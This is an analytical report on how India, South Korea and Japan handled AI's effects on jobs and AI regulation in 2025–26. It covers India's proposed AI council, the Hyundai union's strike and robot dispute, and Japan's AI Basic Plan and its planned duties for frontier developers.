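Goldman Sachs expects AI to eliminate fewer jobs in India than in other countries because so much Indian work is physical, according to Business Today's *AI may reshape Indian jobs, but physical work could offer some protection* (2026). The bank sees a growing effect on services, including the software and support work Indian companies do for foreign clients. India's Press Information Bureau says the technology industry employs over 6 million people. Multinationals also run more than 1,700 "global capability centers" in India, which employed over 1.9 million people by the 2023–24 fiscal year, according to *Economic Survey*, a New Indian Express report on the finance ministry's findings.

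India's technology industry employs about 6 million people, fewer than the number of new jobs the country needs every year. If AI eliminated a tenth of the industry's jobs, India would have to replace 600,000, about as many as it needs to create each month. But these jobs are formal and well paid, which is scarce in the rest of the economy, and the industry earns much of India's export revenue.

Finance ministry economists warn in the 2025–26 Economic Survey's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* that foreign companies that once sent much of their work to India may no longer need to. The industry that does this work could then have much less to offer.

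The Press Information Bureau presents generative AI as a way to close skill gaps, citing evidence that it raises productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among new or less skilled workers. The figures match a study of customer support, which is work that Indian call centers do. If each agent handles 14% more queries and the number of queries stays the same, the employer needs about 12% fewer agents. If beginners handle 34% more, it needs about 25% fewer of them. Employment holds up only if lower costs bring in enough new business, and new graduates have the most to lose if they don't.

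The economists studied US professional, business and information services, where companies adopted AI early. They used monthly data from March 2016 to July 2025 and accounted for wages, prices and interest rates. After December 2022, as generative AI tools spread, economic growth came with a smaller rise in employment in these services than before. They found no such change in the rest of the private sector.

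The economists did not claim that AI caused the change. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterward, which could produce the same pattern in the same industries. The economists also suggested, from another estimate in the model, that firms had taken on staff to introduce AI. That inference is weak because, in a model of this kind, the estimate taken alone describes an economy with zero output, so its sign is little evidence of actual hiring.

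### A council to pace AI

The finance ministry's economists had already examined AI and work in the Survey of January 2025, where they concentrated on preparing skills, data and institutions. A year later, they thought that companies tend to use a new technology to help workers at first, then feel pressure to replace them once the market is saturated and higher productivity no longer cuts costs much.

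They also wrote that advanced economies are deciding how AI can raise productivity "in the face of labour shortages and an ageing population." India's regulatory choices would instead have to fit its own economy, and would influence how fast AI spreads and who gains from it.

The economists thought that in a country with plenty of workers, rapid AI deployment could displace people faster than they find new jobs, while delay could keep companies' productivity low. If AI eliminated 3 million service jobs over ten years, India would need 300,000 more jobs a year on top of the 7.85 million it already needs, an increase of about 4%. If the same losses came over two years, it would need 1.5 million more a year, an increase of 19%.

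The economists therefore wanted the AI Economic Council to set the pace of adoption, and warned that replacing workers with machines unchecked would be destabilizing. The idea made headlines, including NewsDrum's *Eco Survey favours AI Economic Council to calibrate adoption pace* on January 29, 2026, the day the government presented the Survey to parliament.

Under the proposal, every major AI deployment would need a credible path to a net benefit, such as more jobs or better public services. Officials would assess the effect on workers beforehand and plan for those who would lose out, accounting for informal work, uneven skills, regional differences and India's thin safety net. The council would also work with companies on a ten-year roadmap showing which jobs AI would automate, which it would assist, and where jobs would be lost.

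The council could then sort uses of AI into "deploy now," "pilot" and "defer," depending on whether the data, skills, laws and labor market were ready. The economists gave no examples, but a voice service that tells farmers crop prices in their own language might go ahead now because it displaces few people. A program that reads X-rays might need a pilot, and a bank that wanted to close its call centers might have to wait until the staff could retrain. The economists did not explain how the council would make a private bank wait, although they wanted companies to register AI products so officials could track deployment.

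### What the government created instead

On April 16, 2026, the Indian government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, which it said put into effect both the Survey and the IT ministry's AI guidelines of November 2025, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body to Steer National Strategy* (2026). India had no body called the AI Economic Council as of December 2026, but the group took over much of the council's intended work. It is to assess AI's effects on the labor market in advance, write the ten-year roadmap and sort uses of AI into "deploy," "pilot" and "defer."

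The economists had wanted the council to be separate from the body that governs AI, but the government merged the two under Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, whose ministry also promotes the AI industry. The finance ministry's chief economic adviser is a member, as are senior officials for science, telecommunications, economic affairs and national security, according to NDTV Profit's *Govt Sets Up High-Level AI Governance Group to Steer Policy, Jobs Impact*. A separate expert committee includes Nasscom, the software industry association, and two other industry bodies, according to Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight*. Neither report names the labor ministry or a trade union among the members, though the lists may be incomplete.

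The group can classify uses of AI, but nothing in its reported tasks or membership suggests that it can stop a company from deploying something it has marked "defer." Unless it gains that power, its classifications are advice, not a job-protection rule. Business Standard also reported that the group planned to direct money to a few uses that would show results within 12 to 18 months. That plan fits poorly with "sequencing over speed," one of the economists' principles for the council. The group did not appear to have published a roadmap or a sorted list by early December.

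### Shortages in a country with spare workers

India has labor shortages too. The economists noted that nursing and care for older people are already understaffed, and expected demand to grow as the population ages. They proposed training more nurses, care workers, surgeons, electricians and metalworkers, and helping them move to where the jobs are. Japan's government also tries to recruit care workers, but it subsidizes robots for nursing homes too. The shortage is similar in both countries, but Indian officials see it as a source of jobs for people who need them.

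The economists overstated how quickly India is aging when they wrote that its dependency ratio would double in the next decade. The ratio compares people too old or too young to work with those of working age. The United Nations projects that even the number of people aged 65 or older per 100 of working age will not double until about 2050.

Some Indian states are much further along in aging. In 2021, about 16.5% of people in Kerala, in the south, were 60 or older, compared with 7.7% in Bihar, in the north. Women in Kerala and neighboring Tamil Nadu were having about 1.5 children on average, half as many as women in Bihar. N. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, has urged families to have more children. For now, southern employers can recruit from younger states, whereas Japan and South Korea would have to admit more immigrants. As Kerala ages, a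 national plan that slows AI to protect jobs in Bihar might suit it less and less.

### "Innovation over Restraint"

The IT ministry published *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025) almost three months before the 2025–26 Survey. The guidelines mainly aim to encourage innovation, and they adapt seven principles from a central bank committee on AI in finance. One of these, "Innovation over Restraint," gives responsible innovation priority over caution when all other things are equal. The principle is milder than its name, because other things are not equal when one product is more dangerous than another. The drafting committee's preference for innovation is clearer in the policies it chose.

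The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage, because existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime covered many of the risks. It preferred voluntary codes, and companies that followed them could receive rewards such as government certification or access to regulatory sandboxes. Regulators were to avoid licenses and mandatory approvals unless necessary. Companies could report accidents to a national database without fear of penalties. Some voluntary measures might become compulsory as the industry matured.

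The committee also wanted to regulate uses of AI through each sector's existing regulator, rather than regulate the underlying technology. This works for a bank's lending software, which the central bank can inspect, but it leaves a gap for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a weapon, because the danger may arise outside any regulated sector.

The committee's six risk categories include loss of control over AI systems. It recommended requiring human oversight, especially in critical infrastructure, and suggested automatic circuit breakers for systems that act too quickly for a person to supervise, such as trading software. Job losses are not among the six categories. The committee expected wide adoption of AI to raise productivity and create jobs, and left the effect on labor for India's AI Safety Institute to forecast.

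The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation at this stage, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025).

### The jobs message at the New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, less than three weeks after the finance ministry's economists had warned about destabilizing job losses. Shortly before the summit, the Press Information Bureau published a much more optimistic account, saying India's approach would bring "job transformation instead of job displacement." The bureau described the workforce as young, digitally skilled and easy to train, with more than 65% of the population under 35. It mentioned the proposed council but not the economists' warning.

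Its best evidence was the demand for AI skills. Between January 2023 and March 2025, the share of South Asian job postings related to AI rose from 2.9% to 6.5%, and these jobs paid 28% more than others. But most of the growth was in well-paid urban office work, especially in Bangalore and Hyderabad. The figures show that some workers will benefit from AI, but not that a call-center agent in a smaller city can move into one of these jobs.

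At the summit, several frontier developers voluntarily committed to test their models in more languages and to share anonymized data on how people use AI, partly to inform policy on jobs. These commitments did not cover dangerous capabilities.

The government's main remedy is training. By the time of the summit, 2.53 million people had registered with FutureSkills Prime, a program that the IT ministry runs with Nasscom. In August 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a target of training 10 million young people in AI skills within a year, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). That target exceeds the number of new non-farm jobs India needs each year. Training can help workers compete for jobs or do them better, but employers also have to create enough jobs for the people trained.

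### Pathogens, and binding rules last

The Survey's economists discussed severe harms from AI at length, which is unusual for a finance ministry publication. They compared AI with nuclear energy and medicines, which need institutions that constrain them as well as ones that promote them. In their most alarming example, a motivated person without formal training could in principle engineer a pathogen using cheap gene-editing kits sold to hobbyists and AI models that generate genetic sequences and guide laboratory work. They cited no experiment showing that a novice could do this, but saw the possibility as a reason to test models regularly.

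They also distrusted what developers report about their own models. Drawing on assessments by AI Lab Watch, an independent organization, they wrote that large companies hide how they conduct safety evaluations, interpret the results dubiously and offer no public evidence that their safeguards exist. They concluded that publishing the evaluations must become a "non-negotiable condition." They also called for whistleblower protections, and for the safety institute to test high-risk models jointly with its British and American counterparts.

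Yet they did not explain how the government would enforce that condition. Their separate framework for data would require companies that use Indian data on a large scale to publish documentation of their models and assessments of high-risk deployments, and to monitor and report harm after release. These requirements do not include tests for dangerous capabilities. Their roadmap puts coordination first, then capacity, and "binding policy leverage last." They would write obligations for AI companies into law in the medium term, according to each company's scale and sector. But they concluded that India could not defer questions of safety, and that regulation had to develop alongside deployment instead of after it. It is hard to do that while leaving binding rules until last. The government could come closer by buying AI only from companies that publish their evaluations, which might not need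 a new law. The economists proposed this kind of leverage for other duties, by linking compliance to government contracts and access to public data.

The economists' main reason for waiting was cost. Much of the work of complying with a rule is the same for companies of any size. An audit that costs 10 million rupees takes 10% of a start-up's revenue if it earns 100 million rupees a year, but only 0.01% if a company earns 100 billion. The economists feared that rules rich American companies could absorb would stifle India's smaller ones. They also thought India should build small models for particular tasks instead of spending scarce money and computing power chasing frontier models.

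The cost argument is a good reason to exempt start-ups, but not the largest developers. The economists proposed a similar threshold for data. Companies using Indian personal data on a large scale, including to train general-purpose models, would have to keep a copy of the relevant data in India, and regulators could order them to delete data, retrain a model or suspend its use. Start-ups and research institutions would have lighter duties. The economists were willing to place heavy obligations on large foreign developers when the issue was control over Indian data and the profits from it, but for tests of dangerous capabilities they relied mostly on an institute with no stated power to compel anyone.

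India has been slow to build that institute. In November 2025 the IT ministry's drafting committee described it as recently established, but two months later the finance ministry's economists called it "proposed". In November 2026 Mint reported that the government was still working to make it operational.

### A change of course in October 2026

In 2026 the government adopted or drafted binding rules, but mostly for particular uses of AI. In February the IT ministry placed new duties on online platforms to deal with deepfakes and other synthetic content. In June the central bank issued draft guidelines on the risks of models used in finance. In October the telecommunications regulator proposed holding phone companies responsible for failures of the AI in their networks, including AI bought from others, and requiring them to report serious failures.

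On October 8, Vaishnaw said the time had come to regulate AI (Business Today, *‘Time has come’*, 2026). He promised a consultation paper within about a month, covering safety, a human-first approach, skills, inclusion and limits on harm (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). The list deals with jobs mainly through training and inclusion. Growing concern about AI's risks prompted the change, according to Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*.

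Critics had long argued that existing laws and voluntary norms left gaps, especially over autonomous AI agents and who is accountable for harm. The Supreme Court lawyer N. S. Nappinai makes this case in NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, calling India's approach to technology regulation cautious and therefore late. The rules officials have relied on apply to online platforms. She wants the law to cover anyone who uses AI and to include specific crimes to deter misuse, while leaving businesses room to operate.

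In December 2025 the government replied that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI and that sector regulators will enforce the law (Press Information Bureau, 2025). This is only partly convincing, because guidelines without legal force cannot forbid anything. Protection therefore depends on whether a regulator has jurisdiction and uses it. The central bank can supervise banks and the telecommunications regulator can supervise phone companies, but neither would be responsible for the amateur with a gene-editing kit whom the finance ministry's economists described.

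Officials have a better argument against a single strict rulebook. One told Hindustan Times that the IT ministry can set tighter rules in critical sectors, but that if it tightens rules in general, "it affects everyone." This supports regulating AI use sector by sector, but it is a weak objection to a safety rule for frontier AI.

Reports conflict on whether the planned law would include separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. Citing unnamed sources, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported on November 16 that the government was considering such requirements. Eight days later, officials told NDTV that they wanted to use existing laws where possible and avoid an entirely new system, while adding liability rules and standards for testing AI. Both reports could be true if the government added a few duties for frontier developers to an otherwise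 modest law.

The IT ministry had not published the consultation paper by early December. It was revising the paper to cover advanced models and encryption after new AI discoveries in cryptography, and had no release date, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*. Officials still expected the paper to set out general principles and leave the details to each sector's regulator. NDTV Profit's sources expected a 60-day public comment period and possibly a bill in parliament's Budget Session, which usually runs from late January to early April. If the ministry published the paper in mid-December, comments would close in mid-February 2027, leaving officials a few weeks to draft the bill.

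## 2026: South Korea's robot plans meet its unions and its unemployed young

India's government worries about jobs because so many young people are looking for them. South Korea's working-age population falls every year, yet in 2026 the union at the country's largest carmaker tried to keep humanoid robots out of its factories, and the president warned that most people might one day struggle to find work.

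### The plan to lead in physical AI

On February 25, 2026, the presidential AI committee approved the AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028. It gave ministries 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, more than four fifths of them due by the end of 2026. The main industrial goal is to lead the world by 2030 in physical AI, meaning AI that acts through robots, vehicles and machines. The plan also aims to put South Korea among the top three countries in humanoid robots by 2028. The committee also wants the country to be the world's leading manufacturing power by 2030, according to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026).

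The committee wanted South Korea to build on its strengths in manufacturing and computer chips, arguing that the United States and China are too far ahead in technology and money for the country to succeed by chasing them. It admitted that South Korea was still poorly prepared to lead in physical AI.

Those strengths include skilled workers whose movements can train robots. *This South Korean hotel worker is training a robot* (Kim, 2026) describes how the start-up RLWRLD records staff at a Seoul hotel folding napkins and polishing glasses with cameras strapped to their heads, chests and hands. Engineers then repeat the tasks in gloves that record joint angles and grip force, and use the data to train a robot.

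The committee did not mention aging when it explained why the country needed the plan or should lead in physical AI. It mentioned older people as a group that may struggle with digital services, and aging as a possible subject for joint projects with developing countries. Other officials have linked AI to aging. In a presentation, Kim (2025), who leads an AI policy research team at a state agency, called AI a key tool against low growth, falling births and aging. In April 2026 the government announced a $33 million project to record the know-how of master technicians for use in AI-powered factories, hoping that robots would help offset the shrinking workforce.

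But officials have also defended the robot plans without mentioning population. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea can't afford to fall behind in shift to physical AI*, reports that in August a senior official justified them by citing the country's manufacturing strength and the national security risk that foreign suppliers of models and machines could expose sensitive information or cut off access.

Alongside its robot plans, the committee told the science ministry and the privacy regulator to prepare measures against malfunctions and misuse of AI agents and physical AI by the end of 2026. By the same date, the science ministry and the AI Safety Institute were to plan continuous testing of advanced AI. The committee described leadership in AI safety as a way to win international trust. Its recommendations assign work to government bodies and place no new duties on frontier developers.

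### Hyundai's union and the "massive cart"

In early January 2026, at the CES technology fair in Las Vegas, Hyundai Motor Group showed the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Hyundai planned to use Atlas at its plant in Georgia from 2028 to pick out parts and arrange them for the assembly line, and by 2030 to assemble parts as well. It had not disclosed any plan to use Atlas in South Korea.

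On January 22 the union warned that "not a single robot" could enter a worksite without its agreement, according to The Korea Times (2026). Hyundai replied that the robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid. The union also worried that production would move abroad. Hyundai planned to raise its Georgia plant's capacity from fewer than 100,000 vehicles a year to more than 500,000 by 2028. In a second newsletter, on January 29, the union predicted that Hyundai would move work to foreign plants that could use robots and leave its South Korean lines idle.

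A veto over robots in South Korea would not apply in Georgia, so the union's demand for one could give Hyundai another reason to build cars there.

President Lee Jae-myung responded the same day, telling senior aides that nobody can avoid a "massive cart" rolling toward them. According to The Asia Business Daily's *To Hyundai Motor Union Opposing Robots* (2026), he compared the union's stance to past attempts to destroy steam-powered machines, though he thought the union was bargaining and did not mean its threat. He said robots would work around the clock in dark factories and that society had to adapt quickly.

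The Korean Metal Workers' Union, to which Hyundai's union belongs, asked whether the state's role was simply to let the cart roll. The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Says 'The World Is Coming Anyway'... Metal Workers' Union Responds* reports that the union said its Hyundai branch had only requested talks under its existing collective agreement, and that critics had distorted this into a "21st-century Luddite movement." The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. By April the national union's leader, Park Sang-man, was less eager to reject the comparison. In The Korea Times' *Korea's largest industrial union criticizes employers for shutting workers out*, he said he was not against technology, but that a Luddite-style movement might become necessary if companies refused to negotiate.

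### A strike about pay, with robots attached

Hyundai and its union began their yearly wage talks on May 6, and the talks broke down on July 8. From July 13 to 15, workers ended each shift two hours early. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) presents the walkout as the first in the car industry to stop a plant over humanoid robots, but dates the start of the strike to July 15.

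Most of the other reporting contradicts this. NDTV Profit's *Hyundai Motor Workers Strike Over Bonuses, Robot Job Security* identified the main obstacle as the union's demand for a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit. The union had made that demand for decades, but it looked more realistic after Samsung and SK Hynix paid their chip workers enormous bonuses from the AI boom. A few days into the dispute, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union to double partial strike hours as negotiations stall* listed the union's demands without mentioning robots.

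Robots were still part of the dispute. The union wanted formal talks to guarantee workers' incomes before any Atlas robots arrived, and a fixed monthly salary so that pay would not fall if machines reduced working hours. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) lists new technology among the key issues that delayed a deal. Robots seem to have made a fight over pay harder to settle, but the workers would probably have gone on strike even without them.

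The union held its first full strike in ten years on August 21, and the two sides reached a tentative deal four days later. The table compares the union's main demands with that deal. Most of the terms come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal as attention turns*.

| Issue | Union's demand | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | Up 149,600 won | Up 100,000 won |
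| Performance bonus | 30% of 2025 net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Regular bonus | 800% of base pay, up from 750% | Revisit in next year's talks |
| Retirement age | 65, up from 60 | Rise if parliament changes the law |
| Fixed monthly salary | Full system | Longer-term discussions |
| Dismissed workers | Reinstatement | Refused |
| Robots | No deployment without agreement | Share information and respond to changes jointly |

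Hyundai promised to discuss employment when it introduces new businesses, according to an agreement seen by Reuters and reported in The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s union reaches tentative wage deal, averting more strikes*. The reported terms don't let the union block robots. Hyundai also promised to hire 500 production workers by 2028, equal to about 1.3% of the union's 39,638 members, but retirements could easily offset those hires.

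Members approved the deal with 61.5% of the vote, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal*. The union valued it at 40.84 million won per member for the year. Industry estimates put Hyundai's losses from the strikes at about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales, while the company put its lost sales at more than 1 trillion won. Hyundai's workers had enough power to win a lot of money, but they did not get control over robots. When the union approved the deal, Hyundai said both sides considered AI and robotics essential to the future of its industry, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026).

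### What a robot costs

During the dispute, analysts estimated that a humanoid costs about 14 million won ($9,700) a year to maintain, while a worker costs about 130 million won, according to People Matters' *South Korea pushes AI job protection bill following Hyundai’s humanoid robot plans*. The worker's figure is the full cost, but the robot's leaves out the purchase price, electricity, software and the staff who program and supervise it. The comparison also doesn't account for how much work the robot does.

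The price Hyundai could justify paying for a robot depends heavily on the robot's speed. Hyundai runs two shifts, so a robot that worked as fast as a person and never stopped could replace two workers. Each year it would save 260 million won in labor and cost 14 million to maintain, for a gain of 246 million. If it lasted five years, Hyundai could pay up to 1.23 billion won for it and break even, ignoring interest and the other missing costs. At a quarter of a person's speed, the robot would save only 65 million won in labor a year, and the break-even price would drop to 255 million won.

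The assumed cost of a worker may be too high for the first jobs at risk. Park noted that subcontractors do much of Hyundai's sequencing, the task Atlas will start with, and that their employees usually earn far less than Hyundai's own. If such a worker costs 60 million won a year, the slow robot breaks even at just 80 million won.

Humanoids were still slow in the spring of 2026. At the Seoul hotel that works with RLWRLD, they would have needed several hours to clean a room that a person finishes in about 40 minutes. At three hours a room, a robot working 24 hours a day would clean eight rooms, fewer than the twelve a person would clean in an eight-hour shift. Hyundai has until 2028 to do better, and sequencing is a more regular task than cleaning. But the 14 million won figure is weak evidence that humanoids were already cheaper than people.

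### Why a shrinking workforce can still lack jobs

South Korea's labor shortages are concentrated in work that most young people try to avoid. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, estimated in 2024 that the country would be short 380,000 to 710,000 care workers by 2032. Small factories recruit from abroad because they cannot find enough local staff. Large companies pay roughly twice as much as small ones on average, so a graduate may spend a year applying to Samsung and Hyundai rather than take a job at a parts supplier. As a result, the supplier's job can stay vacant and the graduate unemployed for years, even as the population shrinks.

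Robots may do little to close this gap. Companies gain most by automating their best-paid work, which in South Korea often means the jobs young people are competing for. Small factories with unfilled vacancies are less able to afford humanoid robots. The AI Action Plan includes vouchers to help small manufacturers get computing power, but the committee designed a larger voucher program mainly to create early customers for South Korean AI companies.

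Generative AI has already coincided with fewer office jobs for young people. An October 2025 Bank of Korea study used national pension records to count jobs by age and industry, and sorted the industries by how much of their work AI could do. Between July 2022 and July 2025, jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000, with 208,000 of those losses in industries more exposed to AI, while people in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, including 146,000 in the more exposed industries.

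The researchers suggested that AI takes over routine tasks that companies used to give to beginners, while experienced staff have judgment and contacts that are harder to replace. The falling number of young people cannot explain the pattern on its own, because it should have reduced youth employment in every kind of industry. But the comparison does not prove that AI caused the losses. Technology companies might have cut back after the pandemic anyway, which is also a possibility in the American data that India's economists studied.

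Another reason for caution is that few companies had adopted AI when the decline began. Chang cites a government survey of about 15,000 firms with at least 50 employees, in which only 6% used AI in 2023. The share was 3.8% in manufacturing and 32.4% in information and communications. But a separate study, which looked for AI positions in online job advertisements, found that more than 40% of firms with 500 or more employees had adopted AI. These are the companies graduates most want to join, so AI could hurt young people's prospects long before it affects total employment.

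Chang also describes how this can happen without layoffs. A maker of electronic components began using AI to check its products and reduced its inspection team from 20–30 people to two or three. The existing workers moved to jobs such as managing the AI and analyzing data, but the company no longer needed beginners to inspect parts. Nationally, 9.8% of South Korean workers have jobs that generative AI could largely automate, and 15.9% have jobs in which it could make them more productive.

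The think tank ITIF considers the alarm premature. Its *Hyundai Motor’s Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea’s Real AI Challenge* cites an OECD analysis that found no clear evidence that AI had reduced total employment in South Korea, though some routine jobs and younger workers were under pressure. Construction lost 125,000 to 140,000 jobs in 2025 because investment in building collapsed, which had little to do with AI. ITIF worries most about productivity, because South Korea's output per hour is only about 70–75% of the American level.

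ITIF's evidence and the Bank of Korea's are compatible, because job gains among people in their fifties can offset losses among the young in total employment. That total is an especially poor guide for an aging country, because companies that stop training beginners now will have fewer experienced workers when today's fifty-somethings retire, just when the working-age population will be shrinking fastest. Kim Seok of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions warned that widespread use of robots could cut off the supply of skilled workers in this way. Recording master technicians' movements preserves their current skills, but the country would still need people to develop those skills further.

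### Job-protection rules

In early 2026 Choi Eun-seok and ten other lawmakers from the opposition People Power Party introduced a bill that would require the national AI strategy to address workers' job security and help them move into new roles. An aide said the office had worked on the bill for several years and had not written it in response to Hyundai.

The bill would make the government write about job security in its plans, but it would not require companies to negotiate, give notice or keep anyone employed. It would not be a job-protection rule unless the government later added duties for employers. The proposal to treat AI that manages workers as high-impact under the AI Basic Act would go further by placing duties on companies, but a company that met them could still replace its workers.

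Neither proposal appeared to have become law by early December 2026. The conservatives, who usually side with business, wrote the first, and a small left-wing party led the second, so both the right and the left in South Korea are concerned about AI and jobs.

The Metal Workers' Union wants much stronger rules. It is drafting model clauses for collective agreements that would require employers to:

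- notify the union before introducing AI
- assess the effects on jobs and working conditions jointly with the union
- disclose the data and algorithms they use in personnel decisions
- keep human judgment in those decisions and not monitor workers secretly

Park also wants unions to have a legal right to approve or veto important uses of AI. That would be a full job-protection rule, which Hyundai's union went on strike for but failed to win. Clauses in collective agreements are easier to obtain because they need no vote in parliament, but they protect only workers with a strong union. The subcontractors' employees who sort parts for Hyundai are the most exposed to Atlas and have less bargaining power.

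A trade union law that took effect in March 2026 lets subcontractors' workers demand talks with a larger company that effectively controls their working conditions. It also lets unions strike over management decisions that affect those conditions, which could include a decision to bring in robots. The law gives workers more leverage over automation but does not limit it.

### A "basic society" as compensation

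At the January meeting, Lee predicted that the owners of machines would accumulate enormous wealth while most people found it hard to get work. His answer was to discuss a "basic society," in which the state would guarantee people's essential needs. He recalled that critics had called him a socialist and a communist when he proposed the idea as mayor of Seongnam, a city near Seoul.

This is an odd position for the leader of a country that expects to run short of workers. If robots only filled jobs left by retirees, there would be little need to compensate anyone. Lee defended robots as unavoidable and a basic society as a response to too few jobs, and neither argument depends on the shrinking workforce.

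Under the AI Action Plan, the government is to draw up a plan for an "AI basic society" covering work, welfare and education. Its measures would include providing benefits without waiting for people to apply, improving emergency care and telemedicine, and supporting jobs in which people work alongside AI. Most of these measures would improve public services, which would help people who have lost their jobs but would not replace their salaries.

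ITIF supports temporary payments for people who are retraining, but opposes a permanent basic income because it might discourage them from returning to work. Lee has not settled whether South Korea should have one. In his *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), delivered to technology executives in July, he promised an "AI Universal Basic Society" that would guarantee rights such as education and health care. He said South Korea was still considering a new way to distribute the gains from AI, and that no country had a complete answer yet. He also promised that South Korea would deploy AI faster than any other country, in factories, public services and daily life.

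## July to December 2026: Japan promotes AI use and drafts duties for frontier developers

In July 2026, Japan's cabinet adopted its second AI Basic Plan, and South Korea's president promised to deploy AI faster than any other country. The Japanese plan presents labor shortages as a reason to expect large gains from AI. Because of the risks from "highly capable frontier AI," it also commits the government to reviewing the AI Promotion Act of 2025, which has no penalties. By late November, a government working group had outlined binding duties for companies that provide such models, and penalties for those that don't comply.

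### Labor shortages as a reason to expect more from AI

On December 19, 2025, before the cabinet had adopted its AI basic plan, Prime Minister Takaichi asked for a fuller version by the following summer, with investment targets and institutional reform, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). The cabinet adopted that version on July 14, 2026, writing that AI agents had changed the situation significantly in six months.

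Japan's ministers wrote, in the Cabinet Office's translation, that the country could expect AI to solve many of its problems "precisely because Japan faces serious challenges such as labor shortages." Kushida's argument that people have little reason to resist machines that fill vacant jobs lends this some support. But Japan's greater need for AI had not led to greater use, and ministers conceded that the gaps between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. The claim also fits poorly with the growth arithmetic, in which the same productivity gain adds as much to a young country's output as to an aging one's.

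In slides from the same month, *AI政策の現状* (2026), the Cabinet Office wrote that Japan's working-age population outside Tokyo had fallen by about a fifth in 30 years, or some 15 million people. Citing a report by Mizuho, a financial group, it estimated that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working time, equal to the work of about 12 million people.

That would cover almost all of the roughly 11.9 million workers Japan would lose by 2045 if its working-age population falls as projected and its employment rate stays at the current level.

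The slides also give a productivity gain of 1.3% a year for robots, self-driving vehicles and AI together, far more than the 0.2 points in the government's growth forecast, but the 0.2 points cover only what faster adoption would add. At 1.3% a year, output per hour would take about 15 years to rise by the 21% that a 17.2% saving in time implies. The 12 million is better read as an estimate of how much work the technology could take over. Saved hours ease a shortage only if employers can move them to the jobs that are short of people, for example from offices to nursing homes.

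### Robots, sovereignty and jobs in the plan

The cabinet emphasized two kinds of AI that could draw on Japan's experience in factories, hospitals and public works. Vertical AI serves a single industry and learns from its records and its workers' unwritten know-how. Physical AI uses that knowledge to control machines. For example, a shipyard might use AI to record how its most experienced welders work, then use the data to control a robot.

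Ministers promised to develop a foundation model for robots in Japan, meaning a general model that companies can adapt to particular machines. They also wanted to strengthen Japanese makers of motors, speed reducers, sensors and batteries. They cited projections of roughly 100 trillion yen in public and private investment by fiscal 2040 for vertical AI, physical AI and semiconductors. The English translation is unclear about the split, but two thirds appears to be for semiconductors and a tenth for physical AI.

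The plan emphasizes international rivalry as much as aging. Ministers wanted "AI sovereignty," meaning that Japan should not depend too heavily on any one country or company and should make parts of the AI supply chain that others cannot do without. They described AI agents as important to national strength, including defense.

The measures for rural areas and local government respond most directly to labor shortages. The cabinet offered subsidies and hands-on help to small and medium-sized companies in the regions where shortages are most evident, and support to local governments that must maintain services with fewer resources. The central government was meant to set an example, and by July it had made its own AI service, GENAI, available to 180,000 employees.

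The cabinet also acknowledged that AI agents could put people out of work and widen inequality. It promised to survey where AI replaces workers and where it complements them, then follow up with retraining and other measures. It proposed no limits on replacing workers.

On June 23 the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), an industry group, complained that the government had allowed businesses less than a week to comment on the draft plan, and asked for about a month. The cabinet adopted the plan three weeks later.

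### Loosening the rules on use

The government was already moving to loosen rules on AI use when it adopted the plan. On June 29 its regulatory reform panel called for changing the law to let companies run full-scale tests of walking robots, which the panel thought could help cover labor shortages in logistics, construction and elderly care, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel Calls for Easing Data Center Building Standards*. The panel also wanted looser rules for data centers, because fire and building laws treat the lithium-ion batteries they need as hazardous materials.

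On July 7 the government decided to create a council to overhaul the laws on developing and using AI. Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026) reports that the accompanying guidelines described "AI transformation" (AX), a fundamental review of work using AI, as urgent for coping with population decline. They gave priority to medical and elderly care, transport and infrastructure, working environments, and administrative services.

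The AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council held its first meeting on October 22. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes the council's papers in detail in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (2026). In a discussion paper, the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, argued that population decline had left Japan with a structural shortage of supply and that the country had to rebuild how it produces goods and services. This is the most ambitious form of the demographic argument, because it opens almost any rule that requires human involvement to review.

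The paper proposed principles for that review. Ministries would, in principle, use an advanced technology wherever it clearly outperforms a person, and would replace uniform advance rules with trials and continued monitoring of risk. Trials that collect data for developing AI would generally be legal if they met safety and other conditions.

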